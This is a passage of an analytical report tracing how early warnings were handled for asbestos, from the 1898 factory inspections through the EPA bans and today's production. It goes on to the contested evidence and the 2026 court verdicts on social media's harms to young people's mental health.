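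Gee and Greenberg put the average latency at about 40 years for mesothelioma and 20 to 25 years for lung cancer. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* reports the opposite order in South Korea, with averages of 33.7 years for mesothelioma and 40.1 for lung cancer. *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* reports an average of about 45 years for asbestosis, but British asbestos workers in the 1920s developed it much faster because they breathed far more dust. An average latency therefore depends on how heavy the exposure was and on when doctors looked for the disease. Latency also varies widely among people with the same disease. About two-thirds of the Korean mesothelioma patients fell ill between 20 and 48 years after their first exposure, and *Mesothelioma and asbestosis in a young woman following occupational asbestos exposure* gives eight and a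 half years as the shortest interval known in an adult.

### Exposure in 1960, illness in 1995

Because of this delay, a ban on asbestos can take decades to reduce the number of new cases. Suppose that mesothelioma always appears exactly 35 years after a worker is first exposed, and that a factory opens in 1960 and hires new workers every year, ten of whom will eventually get the disease. The first ten fall ill in 1995. If the government bans asbestos at the end of that year, the workers hired from 1961 to 1995 have already breathed the dust, and 350 of them will fall ill. Ten new cases will appear every year until 2030, and until then the ban will seem to have achieved nothing.

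If the government had acted at the end of 1970, it would have prevented 250 of the 360 cases. But it would have had no mesothelioma patients to cite as evidence, and nobody could have seen any benefit until 2006, long after the ministers responsible for the ban had left office.

Real cases are spread over more years, and the delay can be longer for a whole country than for one worker. In Britain, forecasters expected mesothelioma deaths to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did. People went on repairing and demolishing buildings that contained asbestos, and the risk to those who had already breathed it kept rising as they aged. One victim, a surgeon who died at 47, had used tunnels with damaged pipe insulation under the Middlesex Hospital in London as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973.

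### Warnings from the factories

Lucy Deane, the inspector who described the jagged dust in 1898, also foresaw how people would dismiss her warning. Every unhealthy trade, she wrote, has some "old workers" who seem to thrive because they are the ones who survived. Only reliable comparisons of death rates could settle the question, but she had neither the time nor the means to make them, and nobody else made them for decades. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers still pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party.

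In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said ten people had been working in his room when he joined, and he was the only one still alive. Murray reported the case to a government inquiry on industrial diseases in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable care to control dust, so the disease was less likely to recur. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked what had happened to the man's colleagues. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for equipment to capture the dust.

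By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that conditions in the industry were harmful. They had no better evidence than the British officials who, in 1912 and 1917, found too little to justify further action. Unlike the officials, though, insurers stood to lose money by waiting for more evidence. They might have to pay for the death of a worker they wrongly accepted, but would lose only a small premium by wrongly turning one away.

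The first large survey came in 1930, after an inquest on a Rochdale textile worker called Nellie Kershaw and several reports in medical journals. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Charles Price, an engineer who measured dust, studied 363 asbestos workers. A quarter had asbestosis, including 66% of those who had worked for 20 years or more and none of those who had worked for less than four. The true rates were probably higher, because the survey covered only people still at work and missed those who had left because they were ill.

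Britain responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, together with medical checks and compensation. The rules applied only to certain manufacturing processes and left out the people who sawed, sprayed and removed the finished material in shipyards and on building sites, who often breathed more dust than factory workers. Officials brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities to discover and prevent the disease "were badly missed".

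Latency hid the cancers, but it cannot excuse the inaction in this period. Deane and Murray had found the injuries in people of working age, and the necessary surveys were possible at the time.

### The evidence on cancer

Doctors in the United States, Germany and Britain described lung cancers in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and Germany made these cancers eligible for compensation in 1943. In Britain, the Rochdale firm Turner Brothers had its own doctor look for extra cancers. He found none, but admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the company asked Richard Doll, an independent scientist who had helped to link smoking with lung cancer, to study deaths among its workers. Doll found that people with at least 20 years of exposure had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to stop him from publishing, but the paper appeared in 1955.

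The evidence on mesothelioma was more alarming because it involved people who had never worked with asbestos. In South Africa, a local doctor noticed several cases of this very rare cancer near the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, Christopher Wagner. They toured the area and asked families and colleagues where the dead had lived and worked. Of 47 people with the cancer, all but two had been near asbestos, some only as children playing on waste dumps. Wagner and his colleagues published their findings in 1960.

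In New York, Irving Selikoff could not get company records, so he used those of the insulation workers' union. He examined 392 men who had started at least 20 years earlier and found asbestosis in 339. Their rate of lung cancer was seven times normal. These men installed asbestos products, and his results showed they were in more danger than the factory workers the British rules covered. Selikoff presented his findings at a New York conference in October 1964, where Muriel Newhouse reported on 76 mesothelioma patients in London. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and about a third of the others had lived within half a mile of one asbestos factory.

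Later records are consistent with a long delay between exposure and disease. *Malignant pleural mesothelioma in Italy* describes 811 cases from the shipyard area around Trieste. Of the 94 women, 34 had washed the work clothes of relatives who handled asbestos. The patients' average age was about 69, so many fell ill after retiring, when their former employers had no particular reason to notice.

### What the companies knew

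Much of the evidence about what managers knew comes from documents that lawyers for sick workers obtained in the 1970s. In 1935 the editor of an American trade magazine asked to print something about asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, who ran the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed.

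The next year, these two firms and several others paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State to test asbestos dust on animals, and kept control over what it published. By 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, had found tumours in most of a small group of mice. He did not think this proved anything, because he had no adequate comparison group, but it was a good reason to run a larger experiment. Gardner died in 1946, and the companies had the references to cancer removed before the laboratory published its results in 1951. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor X-rayed the company's workers in Quebec and advised against telling several men that they had early asbestosis, as long as they could still work.

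The papers show that senior managers knew about asbestosis by 1935 and that some had reason to suspect cancer by the 1940s. They do not show that anyone in the industry knew about mesothelioma before outside doctors did. At first, the companies relied more on silence than on the manufactured doubt that protected leaded petrol. Silence worked for about forty years, much longer than technology firms have kept their internal research on social media from leaking.

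### Cheap victims and "controlled use"

Asbestos workers needed their jobs, and employers paid little when workers fell ill. For decades, Turner Brothers, whose profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, gave the widows of men with asbestosis about £1 a week. The British government did not compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer until thirty years after Doll's paper, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Because smoking also causes lung cancer, workers who smoked could seldom prove that asbestos had caused theirs.

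From the 1960s the industry's main defence was *controlled use*, the claim that people could go on using asbestos safely if they kept the dust low enough. Latency made this claim very hard to test. A cancer that appeared in 1960 reflected the dust of 1930, and factories had become cleaner since then, so managers could always reply that the danger was past. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". In 1906 Murray had reasoned much as the managers did. In 1965 a paper on the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that its special hazards might have been "completely eliminated", although it would be another 20 years or so before the health of workers there could show whether that was true.

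The official limits turned out to be too high. British rules introduced in 1969 aimed to limit asbestos to two million fibres per cubic metre of air. At that level, a worker breathing roughly ten cubic metres of air in a shift would inhale about 20 million fibres a day. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that about one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level, and the limit took no account of cancer. The inquiry recommended stricter rules in 1979, but the government did not act on them until a television documentary prompted it to in 1982. The programme followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months at an asbestos plant in Yorkshire. Doll called it emotional and unscientific. By 1984 the government had introduced licensing and cut the limits to 0.5 million fibres per cubic metre for white asbestos and 0.2 million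 for brown.

Controlled use also failed as a legal argument. France banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada, then a major exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization. Its appeal body ruled for France in 2001, partly because nobody had shown that controlled use worked for people such as builders and brake mechanics. It also held that a government may base a health measure on the views of a respected minority of scientists. According to Kazan-Allen in *The Precautionary Principle*, Canada's prime minister telephoned Chile's president to ask him not to sign an asbestos ban. Canada banned asbestos in 2018.

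Britain's ban took effect in 1999, a response lag of 101 years. The lag is 86 years if the licensing and limits of 1984 count as the first measures to cut the harm substantially. The outcome is "neglected" whichever date is used.

### Fires, brakes and small doses

People had good reasons to value asbestos. An author in 1919 counted 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s and claimed that asbestos could have prevented 95% of them. Asbestos also insulated boilers and kept brakes from failing when they got hot. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, argued that "asbestos can save more lives than it can possibly endanger".

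The theatre figures do not support that conclusion. Even if the 95% is right, asbestos in theatres would have saved about 105 lives a year worldwide, while by the 1990s asbestos was killing an estimated 3,000 people a year in Britain alone. Asbestos also stopped fires outside theatres, so its true benefit was larger, but much of it went into products such as water pipes, where fire resistance hardly mattered. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s substitutes existed for most other uses. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow spread of substitutes on industry cartels and on the low price of asbestos, which left out the cost of the illness it caused.

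Uncertainty about low exposures is a better excuse, at least for the early decades. In 1930 nobody who had worked with asbestos for less than four years had asbestosis, so officials could reasonably infer that a small amount of dust did no harm. Scientists still disagree about how much less dangerous white asbestos is than blue or brown. This uncertainty could justify controlling dust instead of banning asbestos in 1931, but not excluding the most heavily exposed workers from the rules or failing to enforce them. It was much harder to believe in a safe dose after 1960, when mesothelioma had been found in people who had only lived near a mine.

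### What an earlier ban might have saved

*Late lessons* includes an estimate of the harm from that later delay in the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and costs of 67 billion guilders (about €30 billion). According to a 1999 study for the environmental group Greenpeace, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of those victims and saved 41 billion guilders (€19 billion) in compensation and building costs.

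The study assumes that the Netherlands could have acted almost as soon as experts accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, and that the ban would have worked. The estimated 65% reduction in victims also looks high. If mesothelioma takes 40 years to appear, a ban in 1965 would mostly have spared people who fell ill after 2005, so nearly two-thirds of all the victims would have to fall ill in the last 25 years of the period. That is possible because European imports peaked in the mid-1970s, but 34,000 is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. Even half that number would be a lot of victims from a 28-year delay in a country of about 15 million people.

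### The American ban of 1989

In the United States, the EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, and in 1989 it issued a rule banning almost all products containing it, in three stages ending in 1996. The agency estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives, depending on the method, and cost $450 million to $800 million. Companies challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck most of it down in 1991.

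The Toxic Substances Control Act, the law behind the ban, required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) wrote for the court that the EPA had to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, work out its costs and benefits, and show that it would not be enough. The agency then had to do the same for each stricter option before it reached a ban. The EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation, because it reasoned that no level of asbestos was free of risk. Congress, however, had not asked the agency to eliminate all risk.

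The court also objected to the cost of banning particular products.

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost, millions of dollars | Cost per life, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

Smith wrote in a footnote that, over thirteen years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

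The delay between exposure and disease weakened the EPA's case in two ways. The agency had counted benefits only until 2000 and called any lives saved later "unquantified". Smith pointed out that a worker aged 20 would still be at risk more than thirty years after that. His criticism of the EPA was partly fair, but the cutoff also makes his comparison with toothpicks misleading, because toothpick deaths are immediate. He also wanted the EPA to *discount* each life from the date of illness, which means counting later benefits for less. At the agency's rate of 3% a year, a death prevented 35 years from now counts as only 0.36 of a death prevented today.

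Smith's objection about substitutes was stronger. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives the EPA expected to save, and the court thought a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars could be reasonable, since most new cars already used something else. But older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and an engineering study the EPA had commissioned left it unclear whether other linings would stop them as safely. The agency had not estimated how many extra road deaths might result, or compared the cancer risk from asbestos pipe with the risk from making plastic pipe.

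Judges had let the EPA restrict leaded petrol under the Clean Air Act on evidence of a significant risk. The evidence of harm from asbestos was far stronger, but the EPA lost in court because the Toxic Substances Control Act also required it to prove that no milder restriction would be enough. After the ruling, the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under that act, which became known as a "dead letter", according to Rothschild (2024).

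American companies largely gave up asbestos anyway. They used 803,000 tons in 1973 and no more than 500 tons in any year since 2018. *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey summary (Flanagan, 2026), attributes the fall to concerns about health and legal liability. Lawsuits grew rapidly after 1973, when the Fifth Circuit upheld an insulation worker's claim against the manufacturers. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while still profitable, to deal with the claims. The courts did more than the regulators to make companies pay for the harm, but only after the victims had fallen ill.

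### The rule of 2024

In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable. The first rule made under the new process was a ban on the remaining uses of white asbestos, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists.

By then little was left to ban. Eight American plants still used asbestos screens to make chlorine, and importers brought in some asbestos gaskets and about 1,800 sets of asbestos brakes a year. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) estimates that converting the chlorine plants would cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion, though most would have converted eventually and would save energy as a result. Because so few people were still breathing the dust, the EPA valued preventing the cancers it could count at only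 $3,000 to $6,000 a year. The rule would almost certainly have failed the 1991 test. It banned imports of raw asbestos from May 2024, although American companies had imported none since 2022. Most of the chlorine plants must stop using asbestos by 2029 and the rest by 2036, and one use of gaskets in handling nuclear waste may continue until the end of 2037.

The chemical industry argued in court that the ban went too far, and a steelworkers' union and several health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026) because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The firefighters' unions had cited data showing that their members get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court considered the added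 risk from a weaker rule too speculative, according to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*. When a disease takes decades to appear, people can usually show only a risk of harm while there is still time to prevent it.

The ban therefore remains in force, and in July 2025 the EPA abandoned a plan to reconsider it. The court did not rule on whether the ban was lawful. Two months before that decision, it had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The 2024 rule does nothing about the asbestos already in older American buildings.

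### Deaths and production today

Asbestos is linked to more than 40,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to *EPA Bans Ongoing Uses of Asbestos*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work. Most of these deaths are from lung cancer. Doctors usually cannot tell whether asbestos caused a particular case, so both totals rely on statistical models.

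Mines in 22 countries produced about 4.8 million tonnes of asbestos in 1980, according to *History before It Happens*, by IBAS, a group that campaigns for a global ban. Only four countries still mine it on a large scale. Flanagan puts their output in 2025 at 960,000 tonnes, with Russia at 310,000, China and Kazakhstan at 250,000 each and Brazil at 150,000. The Russian figure is probably too low. The previous edition, USGS (2025), gave 600,000 tonnes for Russia in 2024, and *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (Kazan-Allen, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said newer data show Russia producing at its usual level. If Russia produced 600,000 tonnes again in 2025, the world total would be about 1.25 million tonnes, roughly a quarter of the 1980 figure.

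Most asbestos now goes into cement pipes, roofing and other building materials in Asia. Brazil's supreme court ruled asbestos mining unconstitutional in 2017 and upheld that decision in 2023, but the country's only mine is still operating. A 2024 state law gives it five more years, starting when the company and the state agree on a closure plan. They had not agreed on one by September 2025. If the disease continues to take as long to appear as it has so far, many of the people who fall ill from installing asbestos roofing this year will not do so until the 2060s.

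## Social media, with warnings about harms that are hard to measure

The harms that people predicted from social media, such as loneliness, political hatred and depression, are hard to measure because they were all common before it existed. Doctors could trace mesothelioma to asbestos because almost nothing else causes it, but no doctor can say whether a particular teenager would have become depressed without Instagram. Researchers still disagree about whether social media has made many teenagers depressed or hardly any. Some of the warnings were also much better founded than others.

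### Isolation

In 1998, Robert Kraut, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues published *Internet Paradox*, a study of 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. The researchers gave families computers and internet connections, and used software to record how long each person spent online instead of relying on participants' memories. People who used the internet more later talked less with their families and reported smaller social circles and more loneliness and depression. The effects were small, and the study had no comparison group of families without the internet.

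In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut's team reported that most of the harm it had found earlier had disappeared when it went back to the same people. The team also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this group, heavier internet users generally became more sociable. Extroverts gained the most, while introverts who used the internet heavily became lonelier. One likely reason the harm faded is that few of the Pittsburgh families' friends were online in the mid-1990s, so the families often spent their time online with strangers. A few years later, their friends were online too.

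The warning was close to a false alarm about the home internet, but it is less clear whether it applies to smartphones. Jean Twenge and colleagues reported in 2021 that loneliness at school had risen among 15-year-olds in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018, as smartphones spread. But many other things changed in those years, and because loneliness rose in nearly every country, researchers have few unaffected countries for comparison.

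### Political fragmentation

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet would let people filter out views they disliked. He based the warning on *group polarization*, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk mainly to one another. If citizens sorted themselves into such groups online, he expected them to grow more hostile and have fewer facts in common.

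Americans have become more hostile to the opposing party since then, but the internet may not be the main cause. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization had grown fastest among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. They later found that hostility between parties had fallen in several other rich countries where people were online just as much.

Experiments have given mixed results. During the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to show about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. Three months later the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed. In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to the other party further down people's feeds.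 After ten days, participants felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 100. Americans' feelings towards the other party normally cool by that much over about three years.

These results are compatible if angry posts matter more than posts that readers already agree with. Sunstein would then have been partly right about the harm but wrong about what mainly drives it. The outcome is unresolved, partly because three months is a short time to undo habits that people formed over a decade.

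### Incitement in Myanmar

The warnings about Myanmar were more specific, and they came true within a few years. In November 2013 the Australian film-maker Aela Callan told a senior Facebook executive that people were using the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. The journalist Steve Stecklow, who reported on these warnings in 2018, found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts.

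In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators estimated that at least 10,000 people died. In 2018 Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, hired dozens of Burmese speakers and admitted that it had done too little to stop people using the site to incite violence.

The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades, and serious violence broke out in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar had internet access. So nobody can say how many people would have died without Facebook. Better evidence of causation comes from Germany, where Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared attacks on refugees in towns with more and fewer Facebook users. Attacks rose more in the towns with more users when anti-refugee posts were common across the country, but this difference largely disappeared during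 internet or Facebook outages. Outages have no obvious connection to local attitudes toward refugees, so the pattern is hard to explain unless the posts contributed to the attacks.

The outcome in Myanmar counts as "reduced late", which may be generous, because Facebook acted only after most of the victims had fled or died, and no binding rule required it to act. The people at risk were mostly not its customers. Advertising in Myanmar brought in little money, and hiring enough reviewers for one small market would have added to Facebook's costs.

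### Compulsive use and unhappiness among the young

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. This was an explicit prediction, but the academy based it on only a few studies, and psychologists criticized the academy at the time for treating a correlation as a diagnosis.

In February 2013, Tristan Harris, a product manager at Google, sent ten colleagues a presentation of more than 140 slides called *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*, which soon spread to thousands of Google employees. He argued that a few companies were shaping how people everywhere spent their attention, and that phones exploited a known tendency to check more often when rewards come unpredictably, as on a slot machine, than when they come every time. Google made Harris a "design ethicist" but changed few of its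 products in response. His presentation was about distraction and lost time and did not predict depression, so people who cite it as an early warning about teenage mental illness are reading later worries into it.

### Why the harm is hard to measure

Most early studies asked people how much they used social media, which people remember poorly. In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues combined studies that had both self-reports and device records, and reported an average correlation of 0.38 between the two. Self-reports captured about 14% of the variation in actual use (0.38 squared). Random errors would make a real harm look smaller than it is. But depressed people may also overestimate their phone use, which would make the harm look larger.

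The effect may also run both ways, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for company. Two large studies that followed children over time had conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children and found that when a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year, while symptoms did not predict later use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester for three years and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms.

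An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Ine Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week in 2019. After passively browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest showed no change. The sample was small and the researchers measured only momentary moods. Still, the average effect could be close to zero even if one teenager in ten is worse off.

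Companies could answer many of these questions, because they hold exact records of use and can change a feature for millions of randomly chosen users. Outsiders need the companies' permission to use those records or run such experiments, an arrangement that Michael Wagner, the independent observer of the 2020 election studies, called "independence by permission". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified against Meta, said the company usually ran very short experiments, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A test that lasts a few days can show whether a notification brings people back, but is unlikely to detect a slow decline in their mental health.

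### What the experiments found

In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited more than 2,700 American adults who used Facebook. They paid a randomly chosen group about $100 each to stay off it for the four weeks before that year's congressional elections. Those who stayed off had about an extra hour a day and spent much of it offline. They felt slightly happier, knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Many still used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

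Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's spread through American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Because the site opened to one college after another, they could compare students' answers to a national health survey at colleges that had it with answers at colleges that didn't yet. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as other studies have found after people lose their jobs. The effect was larger among students who were more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others. At the time, Facebook had no endless video, and hardly any students could use it on a phone. If the result is right, social comparison can do harm without the features that lawyers have since attacked.

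The largest experiment took place in 2020, but Allcott and a team that included Meta employees did not publish its results on mood until 2025. About 35,000 users stopped using either Facebook or Instagram, some for six weeks and a comparison group for one. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson reviewed 27 experiments and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero.

| Evidence | What changed | Effect, in standard deviations |
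|---|---|---|
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin | Facebook arrived at a college | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 | Adults left Facebook for four weeks | 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Adults left Facebook for six weeks | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Adults left Instagram for six weeks | 0.04 better |
| Ferguson's review | People used social media less, or not at all | 0.09 better |

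A *standard deviation* measures how much people differ. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about four places. Small shifts matter more at the extremes. Suppose that symptoms of depression follow a bell curve and 10% of teenagers have symptoms severe enough for a doctor to diagnose it. If everyone's symptoms got worse by 0.09 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 11.7%, or a sixth more cases. The share would double to 20% only if everyone's symptoms got worse by 0.44 standard deviations, about five times as much.

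The experiments therefore support the claim that social media does some harm to many people, but not the claim that it caused most of the increase in teenage depression. They are also seriously limited, because nearly all the participants were adults, and they knew they had given something up, so some may have reported the improvement they expected.

Another problem is that quitting social media individually has different effects from quitting as a group. A teenager who quits Instagram while her friends stay may miss out on their plans. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if others kept it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. In such a case, an experiment on scattered individuals could miss most of the harm. Amy Orben and Dan Lewer have planned a trial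 in Bradford, in northern England, that limits use for whole school year groups, with results due in 2027.

### Haidt and Odgers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media had caused an epidemic of mental illness among the young. His best argument is that depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, rose sharply from about 2012 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, just as teenagers moved their social lives onto phones. He thinks the effect works on whole groups. When most of a class is on Instagram, even a child who stays off it has fewer classmates to spend afternoons with, so comparing users with non-users would miss this loss.

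Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, answered him in the journal *Nature* that year. Hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects, she wrote, and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Where there is a link, she considered it at least as likely that troubled teenagers use social media differently as that social media harms them. She pointed to other possible causes, including the financial crisis of 2008 and its effects on poor families. Part of the rise may also come from better detection, because American doctors began screening more girls for depression in those years. Her strongest point is that if parents and governments blame phones, they may neglect abuse at home, poverty and the shortage of therapists.

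Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch have also disputed Ferguson's review because it mixed experiments lasting weeks with others that took social media away for a day or so, when people may simply miss it. In the longer experiments, they found an average effect of around 0.2. Their criticism is fair, but even 0.2 is less than half the shift needed to double the number of cases.

Haidt's theory about groups could explain the difference, but it is the hardest part of his case to test. Odgers is right that the evidence for it is thin. Her argument is weaker as a reason to do nothing, because the changes most people propose are fairly easy to reverse. Also, a study that measures use badly and treats each child separately would probably find small effects even if the harm were large.

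### What Meta's own research showed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who was leaving Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*. In the best-known one, a slide from 2019, Instagram's researchers wrote that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. On another slide, they reported that among teenagers who had thought about suicide, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

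Meta correctly replied that the one-in-three figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues. On eleven of the twelve problems in that survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. But the researchers had asked teenagers what they thought was affecting them, which is weak evidence that Instagram either helped or harmed them. If Meta accepts the answers about loneliness, it has little reason to dismiss the ones about body image.

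Meta also had a better study, which lawyers for American school districts disclosed in November 2025. In 2020 the company asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish it. It says the method was flawed because participants expected to feel better. The published experiments have the same weakness. The result added little to what Allcott's team had already reported publicly, so it matters mainly as evidence of what managers knew.

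Documents from the New Mexico trial concern compulsive use more directly. In a 2018 report, Meta employees described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". In August 2022, its researchers estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be asleep. These figures depend on how Meta, rather than its critics, defined a problem.

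### What the juries decided

American courts had long dismissed most such lawsuits because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over the apps' design, including endless feeds and autoplay. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that this relabels editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and that experts keep rejecting the science behind the verdicts.

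On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six. Half was compensation and half punishment, and Meta had to pay 70% of the total. The jury found that the companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of a danger they knew about. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each question, and that two consistently sided with the companies. Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life. YouTube's records showed that she had watched its short videos, which have the endless feed at issue, for an average of about one minute a day.

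The jurors had to decide only whether social media was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's depression, not whether it had caused it. That question is about one person, whereas the experiments estimate an average effect across thousands. The jury could be right about Kaley even if the average effect were zero, because some people may be far more vulnerable than others. For the same reason, its verdict is not evidence that social media harms teenagers in general.

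A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay $375 million to the state of New Mexico, in a case largely about sexual predators on its apps. The jury decided that Meta had misled the public about safety, but did not rule on mental illness. It then had to estimate how many people under 18 would not have used the apps if they had been properly told of the risks. It settled on 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. One juror said afterwards that the number was a compromise, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

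The judge in New Mexico went much further in August. After a second phase without a jury, he found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, who estimated that 26% of the young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. That is nearly twice the share in the bell-curve example above, where the effect that Allcott's team found in 2018 would account for about one case in seven. Ward worked mainly from a single year's survey of pupils, which cannot show whether the depression or the heavy use came first, though he also drew on published studies with stronger designs. He also estimated that social media had given a mental health concern to one in ten of New Mexico's children aged 11 to 17, and that these children made up 21%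 of all those with such a concern. Together these figures imply that almost half of the state's children in that age group have a mental health concern, so his definition must be broad.

Three experts for Meta testified that the studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. The judge called their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. New Mexico law allowed this, because it requires a cause to be a significant link to the harm but not the only cause. Many scientists would accept that social media meets this standard and still reject Ward's numbers.

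### Appeals and settlements

The Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and both companies were challenging it by mid-July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). In New Mexico, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. He limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, required warnings and restricted Meta's chatbots. The order covers only one state and has no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

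Most of the later cases ended before a verdict. Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok all settled with a Kentucky school district before its trial in June. A second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection on 28 October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that it ended within days when both companies settled. Thousands of claims by individuals and school districts remain open.

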